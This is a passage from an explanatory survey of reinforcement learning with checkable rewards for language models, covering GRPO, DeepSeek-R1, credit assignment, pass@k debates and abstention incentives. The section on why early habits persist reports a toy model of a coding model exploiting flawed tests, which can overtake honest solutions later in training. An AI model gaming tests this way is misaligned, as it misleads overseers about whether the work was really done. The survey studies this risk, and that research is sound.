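Clay and colleagues say it is meant to keep the model's language fluent and discourage reward hacking. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model is right 25% of the time, the new policy would be right about 48% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 98% with $\beta = 0.2$. An answer with a reference probability of exactly 0 would stay at 0.

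Recent work on problems with checkable answers gives the penalty little weight or leaves it out. Morris and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 for their harder mathematics problems and dropped it for the easier ones, and Liu and colleagues don't use it. A weight of 0.001 would hardly constrain a model trained to the optimum. The penalty matters more when the score comes from a model of human preferences, because a policy can learn to exploit that model.

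### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had made by training a base model with GRPO without first showing it any worked solutions. The reward had two parts, both of which simple programs could compute. One was for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests. The other was for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because it expected the model to find ways to exploit one.

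Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a small set of worked examples at the start and further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same test.

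Models trained this way come to write much longer answers, in which they go back over earlier steps and check their work, even though the reward did not specify how to reason. Thinking Machines saw the same change when it trained a different model with a reward only for correct answers.

Liu and colleagues call training on verifiable rewards the standard way to teach language models to reason, and GRPO its most common form. Researchers have since changed many of its details, including the clipping limits and the KL penalty. They have also extended it from single answers to agents that search, call tools and hold conversations, which has made the attempts much longer. Clay and colleagues estimate that a multi-turn conversation can easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as AlphaGo.

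### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, much as the operator of Michie's matchbox player gave every move in a game the same credit. Liu and colleagues observe that in a 3,000-token derivation, "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the step that decides the argument. If one of the two passing date programs contains a pointless loop, the update makes the loop more likely. If a failing program handled leap years correctly and went wrong on its last line, the update makes the leap-year code less likely too. As with the matchbox player, these errors tend to even out over many attempts. But generating those attempts takes compute, and the longer they are, the more tokens receive a score they had no effect on.

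The same advantage changes some tokens more than others. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the push on a sampled token as $\hat{A}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This push acts on the raw number that the network converts into a probability. A token with a probability of 99% gets a hundredth of the advantage, while one with a probability of 30% gets seven tenths. Routine tokens therefore change little, and the harder problem is to tell which of the uncertain tokens mattered.

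Most of the token-level remedies keep an answer's average advantage about the same but give more of the advantage to the tokens that seem to have decided the result. Li and colleagues blank out one token at a time, measure how far the model's probabilities for the final answer shift, and give more weight to tokens that cause a large shift. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 51.3 with plain GRPO to 53.7. With random weights the average was 51.1, which is good evidence that the gain came from giving more credit to the influential tokens. Blanking out tokens requires an extra pass through the network for each one, but an approximation that needs only one backward pass per answer scored 53.2.

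Other researchers use the model's uncertainty to estimate how important each token is. For example, He and colleagues prove that a token can't carry more information about the outcome than the model's uncertainty at that point, so they give more credit to uncertain positions. But a model can also be uncertain between two words that mean the same thing, so high uncertainty only shows where an important choice might have been. Liu and colleagues give more credit where the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens is small. In a successful answer with three tokens whose gaps are 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, the tokens get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the answer's advantage.

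Their method raised average accuracy on six sets of competition problems from 29.4% to 35.95%, a larger gain than blanking out tokens produced. But the average answer also grew from about 1,200 to about 3,300 tokens. Runs with longer answers generally scored higher, and two of the GRPO runs used for comparison had settled on unusually short ones. The experiments don't separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of more reasoning.

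For an agent, a natural unit is the turn, which consists of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. One turn-level method, GiGPO, finds situations that several attempts reached and compares how well the attempts did after taking different actions there. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 86.1% of the tasks after GiGPO training and 72.8% after GRPO. The method only works when situations repeat, which happens often in a simulated kitchen but much less often in open-ended research.

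A search agent may never face the same situation twice and may also have no answer key. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) run several attempts at each question and group the final answers by meaning. They weight each group by how many attempts ended there and how well the retrieved documents support it. The reward for a turn is the group's weight times the change in the log-probability the model gives that group's answer. With a weight of 0.5, a search that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4 earns 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69. A later turn that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 loses about 0.35. The sum of the rewards depends only on the first and last probabilities, so the agent can't collect extra reward by repeatedly raising and lowering the probability.

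On seven sets of search questions, this method did better than methods that scored only the final answer without an answer key, and nearly as well as training with the correct answers. It is vulnerable when most attempts make the same mistake. The document-based weights reduce this risk only if the search results don't contain that mistake too.

The third remedy is to use learned critics, which bring back the value estimates that GRPO had dropped. These critics are hard to make accurate early in a long task. Liu and colleagues stopped agents partway through, sampled several possible next actions, played each one out several times, and checked whether an ordinary PPO critic ranked the actions in the right order. Its rankings got worse with distance from the end of the task and were close to chance for the earliest decisions. PPO's results were also mixed. On ALFWorld it scored 54.4% with a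 1.5-billion-parameter model, far below GRPO, but 80.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with GRPO's 77.6%.

They then trained a critic to predict the probability that the agent would eventually succeed, alongside the usual return. The method credits an action for raising that probability, but gives this credit less weight when the predictions are poor. The biggest improvement over the best competing method was 4.1 percentage points, from 79.7% to 83.8%, on tasks in a simulated online shop. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) instead gives the critic other attempts at the same prompt, along with their scores. These show what the checker accepts and how the current model tends to reason, which makes the critic's estimates much more accurate.

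### How much can a pass or fail teach?

Better credit assignment spreads the score more sensibly, but the score is still a single pass or fail. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this is a serious limit. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

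In pretraining, every token supplies some information. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but late in pretraining the model can predict so much of the text that each new token adds only about 3. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score supplies at most 1 bit for the whole attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and an update in May 2025 used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent might write a million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour or two, which would lower the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

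A score supplies a full bit only if the model was equally likely to pass or fail. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the general formula in *bits per sample*. For a pass rate $p$, the most that one score can convey is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

On average, a pass-or-fail score supplies at most about 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25%, or 6.5 bits across the eight date programs. At a pass rate of 1%, it supplies at most 0.08 bits. Being shown the correct answer conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the pass rate, so it gives the most information to a model that would rarely have found that answer. At a pass rate of 1%, it conveys 6.6 bits.

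Thinking Machines predicted that, because a training run supplies so little information, a small number of weights would be enough to store it. One run had about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits. The company froze a model with 8 billion weights and trained an add-on with only 3 million. The add-on learned as well as the full model did when all its weights were trained.

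That result supports Ord's arithmetic, but it also shows that a few bits can be enough for large gains. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests why in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026). Pretraining supplies many bits, but most are about things like the exact wording of a sentence, which have little to do with whether the model can complete a given task, so they act as noise for that task. A pass or fail supplies very little information, but all of it is about the task. Millidge calls this explanation speculative, and it assumes that the score measures what the trainer wants.

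Morris and colleagues make a similar argument and include measurements. They trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. They argue that a model fine-tuned to imitate an example answer has to store everything about it, including details that don't matter, whereas in reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward average out over many scored attempts.

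The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their paper also reports that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K without training under a different test setup, so part of the rise from 76% may reflect learning the expected answer format. Format is unlikely to explain all of it, since under that setup training 13 numbers still raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. The comparison with imitation changes both the training method and the source of the answers, because imitation used answers from elsewhere and reinforcement learning used the model's own. Millidge states that imitating a model's own successful answers also works less well than reinforcement learning, but gives no figures.

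Ord anticipated much of this reply. He describes the figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, and accepts that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much internet text is of very little use. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits breadth, so reinforcement learning would make models very good at the tasks developers choose to train on and do much less for the rest. Pretraining, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had singled out. Millidge, on the other side of the argument, reaches nearly the same conclusion, reasoning that the improvement is narrow because the training concentrates on a narrow objective.

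A later paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate how much computing power reinforcement learning needs. It finds that using 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning typically improves results about as much as using 100 times more when running the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the framing useful but objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

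Both sides agree that reinforcement learning teaches a model little when its pass rate is close to zero. *bits per sample* accepts that the bits from reinforcement learning are unusually valuable, but argues that a model can get them only if it already succeeds fairly often. A model that had to learn the next word after "The sky is" by guessing and being marked right or wrong might need around 100,000 guesses to reach "blue". *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also accepts that a pass or fail could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some of its attempts will succeed once the scoring begins.

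## Does the training create new strategies or select existing ones?

Outcome training can reward only what a model already tries, so it might add no new strategies and only make the model's better attempts more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is mostly what happens. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually solved more problems when both had a few hundred attempts at each.

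### Many attempts at the same problem

Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the researchers draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

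$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of eight date-sorting programs pass their tests, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ shows roughly how many problems the model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the model now has less than a one in four chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts.

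Yue and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

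On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 given enough attempts. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but missed four that the base model had solved. The evidence that training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to expand it, because three of the five other algorithms tested ended level with the base model, or slightly above it, at 256 attempts on the new problems.

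A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in 256 attempts. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning for the grade-school problems that each model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a solution that passes every test.

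Yue and colleagues explain their result by the enormous number of things a language model could write. Almost any answer far from what the base model tends to produce is nonsense and fails, so training keeps reinforcing answers close to those it already gives. AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights, had far fewer possible moves to search through. Training the same base model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised its success rate for every number of attempts $k$, including large $k$. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration or many-turn interaction with an environment might do more.

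### Replies

Later measurements are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model improved on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still call this sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly all of the problems. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity also detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout training. Others use "expansion" for any gain with many attempts, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

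*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training, when it always picked the most likely token, and solved after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But these problems were not hard for it, since 23.5% of its individual attempts succeeded. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting and finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

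Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that nothing new was learned. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its estimated pass rate is 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, is already practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model favours, which can make rare solutions to other problems too unlikely to appear in 256 attempts. In their run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

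Despite that decline, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Luck may explain some of the gains. A model with a true pass rate of 0.2% on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and may succeed in the next 256. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but here each failure scores −1 and there is no group baseline, so training makes the failed answers less likely and leaves more probability for others.

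The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training a partly pretrained model. When the model imitated worked solutions before reinforcement learning on the same problems, pass@32 rose during imitation and then fell slightly. When the model went straight to reinforcement learning, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper suggests that imitation may have already supplied the solutions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. But some runs at that stage didn't improve at all, and on harder problems direct reinforcement learning never caught up with imitation.

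Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a much larger expansion with outside help. In each of three cycles, they found problems at the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain, so the result doesn't show that training on outcomes alone can teach a model a new approach.

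The remaining reply is that most experiments stop too soon. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged training expands what models can solve. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model whose performance had levelled off after 3,000 steps. More steps of the same kind brought small gains and eventually losses. Sampling more attempts per problem worked better, which suggests that too little exploration partly caused the plateau. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts per problem to 32. It helped a little, but the base model still did better.

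### Choosing a strategy and getting better at it

Pass@k counts solved problems but doesn't show how the model solved them, and nobody knows exactly which strategies a model learned in pretraining. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) addressed this by inventing a task and teaching a model strategies for solving it.

The task is arithmetic with eleven numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 7 + 10 gives 6. Each problem uses new symbols for the numbers, so the model can't rely on arithmetic it has already learned. In an evaluation problem, the model must compute the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In an inversion problem, it must find the starting number from the operations and the result.

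Suppose the operations are "add 3" and "multiply by 4", and numbers wrap around at 11. Forward reasoning starts from 7 and applies them in order, giving 10 and then 40, which wraps around to 7. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the operations in reverse order. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 wraps around to 1. So the result, 7, becomes 21, which wraps around to 10, and subtracting 3 gives the original 7. Either strategy can in principle solve either type of problem, but using the wrong one means carrying an unknown through every step and solving an equation at the end.

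The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. One version's solutions used only forward reasoning, another's used only backward reasoning, and the third's were an even mixture. All three versions reached about 80% accuracy on new problems of that length. The single-strategy models were nearly perfect on the type of problem that suited their strategy and much weaker on the other, while the mixed model picked a strategy at random. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only a correct final answer.

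The forward-only model levelled off near 60% and the backward-only model near 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95% in all three runs. The following accuracies are for problems with six to nine operations, including a comparison in which the researchers ran reinforcement learning on short problems instead:

| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After training on short problems | After training on long problems |
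|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues separate two processes. In strategy selection, the model learns which of its strategies suits which problem. The mixed model did this within about 40 training steps, using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. In strategy improvement, the model gets better at carrying out a strategy it already has. The backward-only model had only one strategy, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion came from improvement alone. Improvement was slower than selection and happened only when the training problems were harder than the worked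 examples.

The researchers call selection the larger contributor. Based on the single-strategy scores, a model that matched strategies to problems perfectly, without improving either strategy, would score roughly 70% overall, while one that improved both strategies but still chose between them at random would score roughly 55%. The mixed model, in which both processes occurred, scored 95.7%.

Selection may also explain why reasoning models come to check and revise their work so often. When the researchers raised the share of evaluation problems in training to 75% or 90%, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. By the same logic, a habit like backtracking would spread simply because many training problems reward it.

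Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of small problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. If the worked examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If the examples included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve every part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with a 2025 report by Lifan Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Their evidence comes from one artificial task, a small model and at most 1,000 training steps, and they say that longer training on hard problems may produce strategies that theirs didn't.

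### Coverage

The forward-only model presumably almost never tried backward reasoning, so it had no successes with it to learn from. A base model's coverage of a successful behaviour is the probability it already gives to that behaviour. Clay and colleagues tested how much coverage matters by changing it directly.

Clay and colleagues gave no reward for a partial match in their film-quotation task. The model that began by producing the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts ended at 99.9%, and the one that began near 0.5% ended at 10%. At those starting rates, the first model would succeed at least once in about a quarter of groups of eight attempts, and the second in about one group in 26. The researchers then fine-tuned the weaker model on the quotation until it produced the line 14% of the time, after which the same reinforcement learning brought it to 98.7%. Copies that they had trained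 to avoid the line began at 0.00% and stayed there.

A dense reward gives partial credit. For the quotation, the researchers counted how many single-character changes would turn the model's text into the target and gave higher scores to texts that needed fewer. Eight failed attempts then get eight different scores, so the closest one has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. With this reward, the model that began near 0.5% reached 48.8%.

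They repeated the comparison on one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation correctly and not counting the pair (0, 0) twice. Later milestones earned more reward than early ones, to keep the model from learning to complete only the easy early steps.

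| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the correct answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from sparse rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They report that the unmodified model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had used for fine-tuning. This is good evidence that dense rewards help a model reach behaviour it rarely produces, but weaker evidence that they take it beyond the base model's pass@k, because a model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time would almost certainly solve it within 128 attempts. Even the model that produced the quotation 0.5% of the time would have about a 70% chance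 of producing it within 256 attempts. Neither kind of reward succeeded with behaviours that started at 0.00%.

The experiment also shows that there is no fixed threshold. Two models trained with a sparse reward both had a starting probability a little under 4%, but one mastered the quotation while the other stalled at 10% on the mathematics problem. Only someone who already knew how to solve the problem could write the five milestones, so the dense reward contained part of the method as well as the result.

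### Why random rewards sometimes help

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. This seemed to suggest that many successes of reinforcement learning had little to do with the reward. Clay and colleagues attribute the effect to the base model and the choice of prompts.

Training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts raised its accuracy, as Shao and colleagues had found. When trained with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, the model barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3, a model without Qwen's strong leaning towards correct mathematics, did badly with both sets of prompts. With the 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions were largely unaffected.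 With the 10,000 varied prompts, its GSM8K score, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions all collapsed.

They argue that a likely answer comes up more often and so receives more of the random rewards. On a narrow set of prompts, this strengthens the answers the model already tends to give, which helps only if those answers are usually right. The argument is incomplete, because a likely answer also receives more of the random penalties, and the two cancel on average when the group's mean is the baseline. But a run of luck can still make one answer more common, and an answer that has become rare has few opportunities to recover. Answers that start out likely are the least likely to disappear this way.

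### Correct chess moves that were nearly absent

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also controlled what the model had seen, but on a harder task. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. The model received a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

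In chess, researchers can list every legal move and compute how likely the model is to play it. The researchers did this on test puzzles before and during reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning per position. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that had started outside the top three and below 5%. In one position, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. After reinforcement learning, the right move was the most likely.

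If training only sharpened the model's preferences, making every likely move likelier by the same rule, it would never change the order of the moves, and a move ranked fifth would stay fifth. In one of the models, the best-fitting rule of this kind explained only about 17% of the change, by the researchers' measure. The test positions also didn't appear in training, so the model had never been rewarded for those particular moves. It must have learned something about chess that carried over to new positions.

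This is consistent with coverage being important, because "nearly absent" meant a probability below 5%, and a move with a 3% chance has a nearly 40% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Training also made wrong moves more likely on many hard puzzles, sometimes the same wrong move the model had preferred from the start. At larger $k$, the gains and losses largely offset each other. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest of the four models compared.

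Pretraining strongly affected what reinforcement learning could achieve. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models, which lacked this preparation, soon stopped improving when trained on chess puzzles. Training them first to imitate 1,000 examples of a stronger model's chess reasoning didn't help, so the researchers suspect that the models lacked knowledge of chess rather than the ability to reason.

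### Why early habits persist

When a model already has several ways to earn a reward, its starting probabilities affect which one takes over. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrates this with a toy model in which a policy chooses among a few options. Each option has a preference number, and a higher number means a higher probability. The policy gradient changes the preference for option $i$ in proportion to

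$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward under the current policy. The term in brackets is the advantage. An option with a large advantage still gets a small update if the model rarely chooses it.

Suppose a coding model can try to solve a task honestly, exploit a flaw in the tests, or fail. Honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard. The exploit always earns 1, and failure earns 0. If the starting probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, the average reward is 0.29.

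| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.51 | +0.153 |
| Exploit | 0.05 | 1 | +0.71 | +0.0355 |
| Failure | 0.65 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.1885 |

The exploit has the larger advantage, but the update for the honest solution is more than four times as large as the update for the exploit. With a step size of 1, the probability of an honest solution reaches about 84% after ten updates, while the probability of the exploit is still 5%.

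Longer training reverses this. As failures disappear, the average reward climbs above 0.8, and the honest solution earns less than average. In this example, its probability peaks at about 95% after about 60 updates. The exploit's probability is still only about 5% after 100 updates, but it overtakes the honest solution after about 180. Someone who stopped the run after 60 updates would see a model that almost always uses the honest solution and might conclude that the training had made it safe. Geodesic found the same pattern in its own simulations, where the policy always converges on the option with the highest reward if training continues for long enough.

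Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so chance affects what the model learns. An option with a 5% probability is missing from about two thirds of groups of eight attempts. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups, some runs learned the exploit early because the model happened to try it in the first few steps, even though the starting point seemed safe on average.

If two options earn the same reward, longer training on average widens any initial gap between their probabilities. Both have the same advantage, so the option that starts out more likely gets the larger update. The options could be two styles of writing code, or two motives behind the same action. A model may therefore develop a strong habit that earned no more reward than the alternative.

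Geodesic says that the toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way. The toy model has three options, a single task and a separate preference number for each option. A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so rewarding honest solutions to one task could make exploits on another task either less or more likely. The toy model also can't show whether training creates new strategies, because its list of options is fixed from the start. An option with a probability of zero gets an update of zero, even if its reward would be high.

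## How does the reward shape choices under uncertainty?

A model often can't reliably determine whether its answer is right. It may have learned a date imperfectly, or two diagnoses may fit the same symptoms. Under any scoring rule, some way of handling this uncertainty scores higher on average than the others, and training for the highest average score pushes the model towards it. This happens even if the designers only meant to reward correct answers.

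### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a factual question correctly. If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing earns 0.3 on average, so it is better than abstaining. Guessing would still be better with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer earns −0.5 instead, guessing earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 on average, and abstaining is better.

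In general, let $r$, $w$ and $a$ be the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $pr + (1-p)w$ on average, which is more than $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{r - w}$$

If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of $k$, the break-even probability of being right is $k/(1+k)$. This is one third for a penalty of 0.5, 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Partial credit for abstaining also raises the break-even probability. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and abstentions earn 0.4, the model should answer only when it has more than a 40% chance of being right.

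Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave some. Developers compete on benchmarks, and although these are not training rewards, the usual pass-or-fail reward in RLVR has the same structure. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a single model can be cautious or bold as the situation requires.

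The same incentive appears in the GRPO update. Suppose a model abstains in four of eight attempts and guesses in the other four, once correctly. Without a penalty for wrong answers, each abstention has an advantage of −0.38, the same as each wrong answer, so the update discourages both equally. With a penalty of 0.5, each abstention has an advantage of +0.13 and each wrong answer −0.94. The correct guess still gets +2.29, so the model learns to abstain only over many groups of attempts, in which most guesses fail.

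### When the safe option takes over

Getting the break-even point right doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value $c$ between the two for a safe fallback such as abstaining or undoing changes. In one test, a small network had to get through a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. With $c = 0.4$, GRPO led within a few updates to a policy that always retreated.

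An untrained network that gets through the maze less than 40% of the time does better in the short term by always retreating. But it then stops practising and never gets good enough for the maze to be worth attempting. The policy gradient can't easily reverse this, because it shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. Lowering $c$ doesn't reliably fix the problem. With an algorithm similar to GRPO, a value of 0.1 made the network almost never retreat, while every tested value from 0.3 upwards made it always retreat.

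Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1 - p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithm of a small number changes steeply, so a rare success produces a large update. In practice the trainer divides a fixed amount of credit among the successful attempts in a group, and a lone success gets all of it.

Arora and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with five values of $c$ at once, adding a sentence to each problem to tell the model how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time under the setting that rewarded only success. The most cautious setting reduced this to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the errors had therefore come from problems the model had little chance of solving. The model also abstained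 more appropriately than a standard instruction-following version of Qwen on unanswerable questions outside mathematics, including history and medicine.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead always answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

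$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

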